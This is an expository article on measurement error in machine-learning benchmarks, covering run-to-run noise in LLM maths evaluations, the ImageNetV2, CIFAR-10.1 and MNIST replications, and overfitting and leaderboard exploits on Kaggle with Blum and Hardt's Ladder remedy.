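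An evaluator who averages is also defining "better" as more likely to succeed on a single attempt. Wang gives the example of one model that has a 10% chance of solving each question and another that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average accuracy, 50% to 10%. But if users can check answers and try again many times, the first model eventually solves every question, while the second still solves only half.

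### Thirty problems, twenty runs

Answer noise is most visible on small tests of mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, varied between runs of the same model by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and by up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. The paper's text describes 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but the largest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in its main results is 8.9 points, so 15 is better read as a range.

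One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 15-point range is four or five problems. That range was at least as large as many of the improvements developers were announcing. The OpenRS models, made by further training a small DeepSeek model, were reported to gain 10 to 15% on competition mathematics. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.9% for one OpenRS model and 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0% and also improved on other tests.

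The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. The starting model's single-run scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and averaging ten runs reduces that to 1.5. At the time, reported results were based on anywhere from one run to 64.

Evaluators still have only 30 problems, however many runs they average. For a model that solves 30% of them, item noise alone leaves a standard error of about 5.9 points under the U-shaped distribution. Even a score measured precisely as 30.0% is then compatible with anything from about 18% to 42% on the population of such problems. Pairing helps, but if item noise has the same share as on MATH-500, the lead between two models must still exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from noise. DeepScaleR's 8.3-point lead would only just exceed that with perfect averaging, so the case for it also depends on its results on other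 tests. Bowyer and colleagues' warning about normal approximations applies here too, and these calculations don't account for leaked questions or a harder set of problems in the next AIME.

Some published error bars omit item noise. Messing notes that MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI agents on research tasks, report only the error across repeated runs. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI resamples attempts at the same problems and warns that the resulting intervals can be too tight. The error bars on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, also include only the variation between reruns. Such intervals are too narrow for predicting scores on an equivalent split.

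### When the set-up changes

Some changes to the set-up behave like another random draw. Yuan and colleagues also tested their models with random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. For the reasoning model that had varied most at temperature zero, AIME scores in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six hardware set-ups when they averaged 16 answers per problem, and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. They attribute the variation largely to rounding. But Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of the same model, which would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points with 16 answers and 0.8 with 64. Most of the apparent hardware effect may therefore be random variation between sampled answers.

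Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one model's score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. If each cluster's score averaged ten runs, as in most of their AIME experiments, random variation between runs would by itself typically produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest scores. The hardware may still have had a real effect, but one smaller than 8 points.

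Rerunning the same prompt does not average away the effect of its format. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse when the evaluator left out the chat format they were trained on. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* (2026) reproduces four benchmarks and reports that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions for different types of task. Taking away tools such as calculators or code can have a much larger effect. On MatSciBench, a materials-science test, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% without them. That drop is too large and too predictable to call noise, because the test measures different things with and without tools.

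An agent's score also depends on the environment it acts in and on its harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026) points out that the environment can behave randomly. To measure the effect of the harness, Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench trials of 17 models under six harnesses in 2026. Some models did better with one harness and some with another, and these model-specific shifts had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The corresponding standard deviation for the gap between two models is about 5 points, and neither more tasks nor more reruns would reduce it.

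The leaderboard's own intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing included variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equally good. A company that has already chosen its harness can ignore the variation between harnesses, since it only needs to know which model works better with that harness.

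### How much too small are reported standard errors?

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing for the finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. That range comes from demonstrations in an earlier version of Messing's paper, not from a survey of typical pipelines. The November 2026 version gives 53 to 70% for its applications to safety and political ideology, which means the correct standard error is 2.1 to 3.3 times the reported one.

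Both applications use AI models to grade or label text, and the ordinary standard error leaves out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. The standard error is much closer to correct when answers are graded against a key. In the earlier version's MMLU demonstration, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 91 to 93% of the time. If they missed more often than they should only because they were too narrow, the standard errors were about a tenth too small.

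Kaplan's experiments also show why no single correction fits every comparison. Kaplan took two independent samples of answers from the same model, so that any measured difference had to be noise, and found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability and little from the AI judge. This is compatible with Messing's result because Kaplan used the same judge for both samples, so the judge's general strictness cancelled out, whereas Messing's standard errors account for the possibility that another evaluator would choose a different judge.

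## Test sets collected again: ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Image classifiers have no answer noise and need no judge, so a second test set shows item noise, the distribution gap and the adaptivity gap more clearly. Recht and colleagues chose to collect new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because researchers had competed on both for almost ten years and the datasets' creators had documented how they collected the images.

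### Repeating the recipe

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat and ship, in images of 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers started from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords, and paid students to pick out those that fitted a class. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword to copy the mix within each class. The most common airplane keyword is "stealth bomber", for example, so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test. One author chose about 9,000 candidates, as the students had, and another removed unclear ones, as the original researchers had. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images in nearly the original proportions, without near-duplicates of the old ones.

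ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Its makers never released the labels of the official test set, so most papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Recht and colleagues set out to match those images, nearly all of which came from the photo site Flickr. They collected 208,145 new candidate images, also from Flickr and mostly from the year after the original collection ended. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected every one that contained a given class, such as an English foxhound. At least ten workers judged each image.

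Recht and colleagues then picked ten images per class for the new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, and checked all 10,000 by hand, replacing bad ones over 33 rounds. In one round they found that about half of the "great white sharks" were models or statues, which were rarer in the old set, and swapped some for live sharks. They finished each new set before running any classifier on it, so the results could not affect which images they chose.

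### The size of the drop

Every model did worse on the new images. On CIFAR-10.1 the losses ranged from 3 points for the best model, which fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, to 15 points for the weakest. On ImageNetV2 the convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, lost 11 to 14 points after rounding. The scores fell close to a straight line on both benchmarks:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

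$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

An ImageNet model that scores 80% on the old test set should therefore score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 70% should score about 57.5%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to about 11.

As with ImageNetV2, item noise cannot explain the accuracy losses on CIFAR-10.1. The new set has only 2,000 images, but even the smallest loss is about six standard errors. The fact that dozens of models all lost accuracy adds little evidence, because they were all tested on the same new images and an unlucky draw would have lowered all their scores.

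Recht and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between random splits of the same data. They reshuffled CIFAR-10's training and test images five times and retrained three models on each new split. No score differed from the original by more than 0.8 points, while the same models lost between 4 and 9 points on CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, they measured one network's top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. It was within 0.1 points of 92.6% on each of five held-out splits of the training data, but 84.7% on ImageNetV2.

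Other explanations also failed. About 800 of the 10,000 old CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, which makes the old test easier by less than one point. Retuning one model's settings for the new images recovered half a point. Nine graduate students labelled the images the models did worst on in each CIFAR-10 set, and averaged 0.8 points better on the new ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the new images are harder for the models but not for people.

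On both datasets, the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy has a slope above 1, so better models lost less accuracy than weaker ones. Years of tuning on the old test sets would produce the opposite pattern. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mainly from a difference in distribution between the old and new test sets. They could not rule out a form of overfitting to the old test sets that lowered every model's accuracy on the new ones by about the same amount, because it would shift the line down without reducing its slope.

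### First place

The ranking of the models changed very little, but it did change at the top of ImageNet. The four best entries there are the PNASNet and NASNet architectures, each in two software versions.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (TensorFlow) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| PNASNet (PyTorch) | 82.7% | 72.1% | 2 | 4 |
| NASNet (TensorFlow) | 82.7% | 72.2% | 3 | 2 |
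| NASNet (PyTorch) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| SENet-154 | 81.3% | 70.5% | 5 | 5 |

The former leader fell to third and the model in fourth place rose to first, although both score 72.2% on the new set. Judging whether that change exceeds item noise requires knowing how often the two models disagree. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured this for 66 of the ImageNet models. The share of old images that the weaker model of a pair got right and the stronger got wrong was below 9%, and below 5% for three-quarters of the pairs.

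If each model is right on 5% of images that the other gets wrong, the paired standard error of the gap is 0.14 points on the 50,000 old images and 0.32 on the 10,000 new ones. The old lead of 0.4 points was nearly three standard errors, so it was probably real for that population of images. The lead disappeared on the new images, but that change of 0.4 points has a standard error of 0.35 and is well within item noise. If the true lead on the new population is also 0.4 points, a test on 10,000 images would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

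The published rank tables allow the same check for all the models. The 67 ImageNet models form 2,211 pairs, of which 39 changed order on the new test set, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.96. On CIFAR-10, 25 of 561 pairs changed order, for a tau of 0.91. On both benchmarks, the models in every pair that swapped had scored within about 0.8 points of each other on the old set. These correlations are high partly because the models' scores vary so widely, from 21% to 83% on the old ImageNet set.

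A few changes are harder to attribute to chance. BN-Inception rose from 48th to 43rd on ImageNet, while a small version of PNASNet fell from 44th to 48th, and the gap between them shifted by 1.9 points. Even if only the weaker model is right on 9% of images, that shift is about four standard errors. But this pair is one of the most extreme of more than two thousand, so it is only weak evidence that the new images suit some architectures better than others.

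Ranks can also exaggerate a change when many models have similar scores. ResNet-152 ranked 21st by ordinary accuracy on both test sets, but its rank by top-5 accuracy rose from 22nd on the original set to 14th on the new one. On the new set, less than one percentage point of top-5 accuracy separates 14th place from 22nd.

### Selection frequency

Each image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it as an example of its class. A clear photograph of an African elephant scores close to 1. Pictures of metal nails scored much lower because many workers were thinking of fingernails. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one plausible label, so a test set's difficulty depends a good deal on how many ambiguous images it includes.

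ImageNet's makers had used a cut-off for each class but had not published the values. Recht and colleagues therefore slipped some of the old validation images into the workers' grids and measured their selection frequencies along with those of the new candidates. They then built three test sets from the same pool:

- For MatchedFrequency, they copied the old distribution class by class. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish came from that range.
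- For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per class from those with a frequency of at least 0.7.
- For TopImages, they took the ten images per class with the highest frequencies.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old validation set | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

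Recht and colleagues treat MatchedFrequency as the replication, and all the ImageNetV2 scores above come from it. A team that had built only TopImages might have reported that ImageNet models generalise perfectly. Scores on the three sets span 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet (2012), even though they reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

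The table also shows that workers selected the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the old ones. The new set should therefore have been slightly easier, but the models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of that loss to the matching. In the paper's analogy, someone has a pile of two-headed coins and wants to find coins that behave the same way in a pile of fair ones. They flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. These coins match the two-headed ones on those ten flips, but will average five heads on the next ten.

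With only ten workers voting, an image that 75% of people would tick may get nine votes, and so may one that 95% would tick. Flickr's search results contain many mediocre pictures, so a high count there is often luck. The old ImageNet pictures had already passed one round of selection, so a high count for one of them is more likely to reflect how many people would tick it. Pairing images with equal counts therefore matches old images with somewhat worse new ones. The average of 0.73 could not show this because it was calculated from the same votes used to select the images, and so included the luck in those votes.

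Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. Let $s$ be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Suppose that $s$ follows a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution, which is shifted towards higher values, in the old test set. If $n$ workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

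$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

The matched set is thus a blend of the set its makers wanted and the raw pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, the raw pool makes up 4/14 of the blend, or 29%. Forty workers would reduce that share to 9%, but no finite number of workers would eliminate it. Collecting more images would not reduce this error, because it is part of the distribution gap.

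To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, so the new set's apparent two-point advantage became a deficit of 4.5 points. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. This should not have affected the comparison much, since the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The researchers also repeated the matching using the original votes, with five per image instead of ten, and the average loss of accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noisy votes are the cause.

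They then estimated how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ImageNet images. Reweighting the images by the new votes cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from forty votes are still noisy, so this result has a milder form of the same bias. They corrected for it with the jackknife, which estimates bias by recomputing a result with one worker's votes left out at a time. This reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave a drop of 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of ±1.5 points.

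About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore come from the difference in selection frequency. The exact share depends on the form of the statistical model, though the estimate stayed similar when Engstrom and colleagues varied the model's number of parameters. Some of the other 3.6 points may also come from selection bias. Some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the model leaves out. The old images were also approved by two groups of workers, years apart, instead of just one. Adaptivity could account for part of the rest.

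The correction also weakens one argument against adaptivity. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, on the models that Engstrom and colleagues tested. A slope of 1 still gives no sign that models improved only on the old set, but the extra gains on the new images may have occurred because those images were harder.

### Why the order survives a harder test

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores could fall so far while the order hardly changed, though they present it only as an illustration. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each model $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and model $j$ labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$. As before, $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

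That probability is the chance that a standard normal variable $Z$ falls below $s_j - \tau$, or equivalently that $Z + \tau$ falls below $s_j$. If difficulty is normally distributed across the test set with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $Z + \tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$. The model's accuracy on the whole set is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

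A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but it changes them for every model alike. Whoever has more skill scores higher on any such set. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides turns accuracies into probits, and on that scale the new scores are an exact linear function of the old ones:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}_j) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old}_j) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}$$

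Models A and B from the running example score 70% and 72%. If $\sigma$ is 1 on both sets and the average difficulty rises by 0.5, A falls to 56.8% and B to 59.1%. Both lose about 13 points, and B's lead grows from 2 points to 2.3.

The lead grows because percentages are compressed near 100%, where a large difference in skill moves the score only a little. This can account for the steep line on CIFAR-10 without any change in how well later models generalise. A wide residual network that scored 95.0% on the old set and 88.5% on the new one dropped by 0.44 probits. Subtracting the same 0.44 from other models' old scores gives these predictions:

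| Model | Old score | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| DARC | 96.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Random features (32k) | 83.3% | 69.9% | 67.9% |

A single shift in difficulty reproduces losses ranging from 3 to 11 points almost exactly. The two misses of about 2 points are about as large as item noise can produce with 2,000 images.

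On ImageNet, better models lost slightly more in probits, with a drop of 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.36 for the old leader. In the skill model, this would happen if difficulty varied more among the new images. A little adaptivity would have the same effect, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these scores.

### What would break the pattern

The argument depends on the same images being hard for every model. If models have different strengths, a single skill number cannot describe them, and a change in the mix of images can reverse their order. Mania and Sra construct such a case with three models that score 60%, 70% and 80% and make their mistakes independently. They define a new population that, by their measure, is no further from the old one than ImageNetV2 is from ImageNet. On it the models score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the first model now beats the second by 7.3 points.

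In that example, the weaker model of each pair is right and the stronger one wrong on 12 to 18% of images. For the real ImageNet models, the share is less than 9%. Mania and Sra prove that a moderate shift must leave the scores close to a line if the stronger model gets everything right that the weaker one does. So the models kept their order on ImageNetV2 partly because they were so similar. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), this similarity also lets researchers reuse a test set more often before they overfit to it.

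*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives a near-linear trend in probits for a simple two-class problem. The derivation assumes that each classifier depends only on its training data and is therefore unrelated to the direction in which the test data shift. Training a model on images that resemble the new set violates this assumption. The model may then score above the trend line and, on the new set, overtake models that beat it on the old one.

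### Image sets built in other ways

Shirali and Hardt later departed further from the original collection method in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilding ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a huge set of captioned pictures from the web. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on this version. Shirali and Hardt think this is because ImageNet's makers looked at the pictures when selecting them, which favours stereotypical examples, whereas a caption gives little information about how typical its picture is. This resembles the effect of selection frequency. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the models' ranking still remained stable.

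*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed the classes as well. Its dataset has 1,000 classes chosen to differ from ImageNet's, with 1,000 pictures each, which software selected by caption without human checks. A classifier could tell ImageNet and ImageNot pictures apart 97% of the time. When Recht and colleagues ran the same test on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, their best classifier was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

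Because ImageNot's classes are new, Salaudeen and Hardt had to train the models again from scratch. They used nine architectures, from AlexNet to recent designs, and fixed in advance how many settings they could try for each, to avoid steering the results towards the known order. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the order of the models was identical. Their improvements over AlexNet also matched closely on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

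This is evidence about architectures rather than trained models, since an ImageNet classifier can't predict ImageNot's classes. It is also stronger evidence about large differences in score than small ones. Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that had each been a notable advance, and they warn that retraining can change the ranking of architectures with similar scores. When they trained each one on CIFAR-10 with three random starts, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

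*Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports a clear exception. The study sampled 500 convolutional architectures at random and trained each from scratch on several datasets. Architectures with low error on ImageNet also tended to do well on a dataset of insects, but they tended to do worse on Powerline, another of the datasets.

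## Splits of one pool after heavy use: MNIST and Kaggle

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications could not fully separate the effect of tuning from a change in the images, because nobody had a second sample from the original pool. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers have used since 1994, once had such a sample. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 disappeared, but Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt them in *Cold Case*.

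### The lost digits

MNIST's makers took their digits from a larger NIST collection. Census Bureau employees wrote one part of it, and high-school students wrote the other, which is harder to read. The makers mixed digits from both groups in the training and test sets. A 1994 paper explains in two paragraphs which digits they took, but gives little detail about how they cropped, shrank and centred the images.

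Yadav and Bottou started from those paragraphs and an unusual resizing routine in some old software. They produced a training set, matched its images to the real MNIST ones, and corrected their code wherever the matches were poor. An extra image of a zero in their version was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed. They tuned the code only on training images, then ran it on the test digits.

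As a check, they also rebuilt the 10,000 test digits that had survived. LeNet, a small neural network from the 1990s, got 0.82% of the official digits wrong and 0.81% of the rebuilt copies, so the rebuilding made almost no difference. Its error on the 50,000 lost digits was 1.08%.

| Classifier | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
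| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| TFKR-c | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| TFKR-d | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| LeNet | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-b | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |

(The TFKR models come from a public MNIST challenge.)

LeNet's loss of 0.26 points is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance in drawing the split is unlikely to explain it. As with CIFAR-10.1, the other classifiers' losses add little to that evidence. The ranking hardly changed, with only two of the 45 pairs swapping order (Kendall's tau of 0.91). The classifiers in each of those pairs differed by only four misclassified digits on the official set.

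Choosing a model's settings on the official digits also worked well. The best settings for the nearest-neighbour classifier and the support vector machine were the same on the official and lost sets. For the network with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official set and 1,100 on the lost set, but differences between sizes in that range were not significant in a paired test.

The two sets are not quite a random split of one pool. About half of the official test digits are a random sample from 250 students, whose remaining digits are in the lost set. The other 4,999 are consecutive images from only 48 Census Bureau employees, and different employees wrote the corresponding part of the lost set. If those 48 people had unusually neat handwriting, part of the accuracy loss is a distribution gap.

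Yadav and Bottou point out that the employees' digits are so clean that they contribute few errors. To explain LeNet's whole loss, its error on those 48 writers would have to be about half a percentage point lower than on the other employees, a large gap for a network with an overall error of only about 1%. Some of the loss is therefore probably due to adaptivity or chance. Even if all of it were due to adaptivity, 25 years of reuse would have made LeNet's error look about a quarter of a point too low, give or take 0.2.

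### Why an order outlasts a score

Each new use of a test set is another chance for a lucky result. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, $K$. Yadav and Bottou use it to show why a test set remains useful for comparing models long after its absolute scores become unreliable.

In their example, two classifiers label 10,000 digits. The first makes 200 errors and the second 170. They share 160 of these, so 40 digits fool only the first classifier and 10 fool only the second. The paired test statistic is

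$$\frac{40 - 10}{\sqrt{40 + 10}} = 4.24$$

If the classifiers were equally good, a result this favourable to the second would occur about 1.1 times in 100,000. Dividing 0.05 by that probability gives roughly 4,500, so the conclusion still holds after correcting for about that many comparisons.

The first classifier's 2% error rate has a standard error of 0.14 points. After correction for 50 experiments, its 95% interval is about half a point either way, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%. Correcting for just two experiments is enough to include it. The paired comparison can still distinguish the classifiers after correction for more experiments because the 160 errors they share cancel, whereas those errors add noise to the single score.

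The correction assumes that the researcher lists all the comparisons before seeing any results, but in practice people look at a score and then decide what to try next. A score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values, and each could in principle lead to a different second model, so a worst-case count would exceed 4,500 at the second step. The calculation explains why comparisons stay reliable longer than scores do, but it does not guarantee that they stay reliable through decades of tuning.

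### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, has repeated this kind of experiment many times. It usually divides a competition's test items at random into a public and a private split, then releases them all, shuffled together and without labels. Contestants submit predictions for every item but see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winners.

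In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Because test data is usually split at random into public and private sets, they used the difference between the public and private scores to estimate the adaptivity gap. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy.

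Across all submissions, public and private accuracy nearly always rose together. In most competitions, the average difference between the two was within two points, and it was about as likely to favour one split as the other. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had problems with their data. One had a split that was not random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private split of 90 to 209 items.

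Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues examined the top 10% separately. In a large competition to predict insurance purchases, those submissions did about one point worse on the private split than on the public one. With 59,657 public and 139,199 private items, that difference is about four standard errors. In a speech-recognition competition, the top submissions did slightly better on the private split.

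They also calculated the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as each real one. To do this, they kept the submission's total number of mistakes fixed and considered random divisions of the items into two parts of the right sizes. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, gaps too large for chance were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions. Tuning would produce this pattern, but sorting by public score also favours submissions that were merely lucky on the public split. Submissions built with the same software also tend to deviate together, which makes the individual probabilities hard to interpret.

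Overall, they found little sign of substantial overfitting, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. They tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against it.

### How far the leaders move

Roelofs and colleagues left out changes in rank because, when scores are close, ranks can change a lot without any overfitting. If 1,000 teams are spread evenly over two points of accuracy, a half-point change in one team's accuracy moves it about 250 places.

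Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, tested whether the top submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality differed significantly. They compared the leader on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine submissions, using the 8,400 private items. After a Bonferroni correction, only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader. *Machine learning for medical imaging* reports that in eight Kaggle competitions on medical images, the shift between public and private scores was often larger than the winner's margin over the top 10%.

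A leaderboard can also be stable. In a competition to reconstruct particle tracks, the first 19 places were identical on the public and private leaderboards, according to *The Tracking Machine Learning challenge* (2019). The public split had only 36 particle collisions and the private one 89, but the gaps between the leaders' average scores were mostly large compared with the variation between collisions.

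The largest reversals come from splits that are not random. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes a competition to forecast Walmart sales in which the public and private splits covered different periods. Many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had been rising, which improved their public scores. Sales then did not rise as expected, and some teams that had not scaled their forecasts this way climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places. Tuning to the public split did so much damage because the population had changed.

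Hidden tests for AI agents can have the same problem. In the planning track of one 2025 competition, the average score fell from 54.0 in the public phase to 42.7 in the hidden phase, and the rank correlation between the phases was 0.69. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) concludes that the two phases rewarded different behaviour, so the drop cannot be attributed to overfitting alone.

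### Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

Deliberately exploiting a public leaderboard can distort its scores far more than ordinary tuning does. In a Kaggle competition on lung cancer, the public split had scans from 198 patients. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes how one contestant used the five-digit precision of the published scores to work out every hidden label. Several others copied the method and got perfect public scores.

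Blum and Hardt describe a simpler attack that works on any test with two possible labels. The attacker submits many lists of random labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the public items, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 public items, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 52.6%, but the majority vote would score about 61%. The vote's accuracy on new items would still be 50%.

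Their remedy, the Ladder, is a rule for deciding which scores to publish:

1. The leaderboard stores the contestant's best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the leaderboard computes its score privately.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. Otherwise, the leaderboard shows the old score again.

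The contestant therefore learns nothing from small fluctuations. With a margin of two points and a best score of 70%, a contestant whose next submission scores 71% would still see 70%. The rule also limits how many different sequences of feedback a contestant can receive, because the reported score can rise by the full margin only so many times before it reaches 100%. Fewer possible sequences mean fewer models that the contestant could have been led to try, which addresses the weakness in the Bonferroni argument.

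For $k$ submissions and $n$ public items, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, so a contestant gains little even by submitting many times. The guarantee covers only the best score so far.

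Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. This is a lenient test, at roughly a 15% significance level. The proof does not cover this version, but it resisted the majority-vote attack in their simulations. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from the photo competition, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed.

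The Ladder may also help explain why ordinary leaderboards remain reliable after so much use. A researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignores smaller differences, is in effect following the same rule.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Similarity between models also protects against the effects of heavy use of a test set. A new model that gets almost the same items right as an old one benefits from the same lucky items, so testing it adds few new chances for a lucky score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* measures this similarity for 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

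The study then calculates how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models with 75.6% accuracy, the standard calculation gives about 257,000. Accounting for the similarity gives about four times as many.

Both figures apply to models that researchers choose before seeing any scores. The paper also proves a bound for models chosen in response to earlier scores, but this bound improves on the standard one only if the possible models are similar enough. An automated search for CIFAR-10 models suggests that they can be. The 20 top-ranked configurations had an average accuracy of 96.9%, and pairs of them agreed on 97.6% of images. They would have agreed on about 94% if their mistakes were independent.

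This protection depends on researchers continuing to build similar models. Blum and Hardt's attack works so well partly because its random lists have nothing in common.

### Public and hidden sets matched by difficulty

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The first version had two of the problems described above. Its public evaluation set was generally easier than its private one, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The organisers had also used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them.

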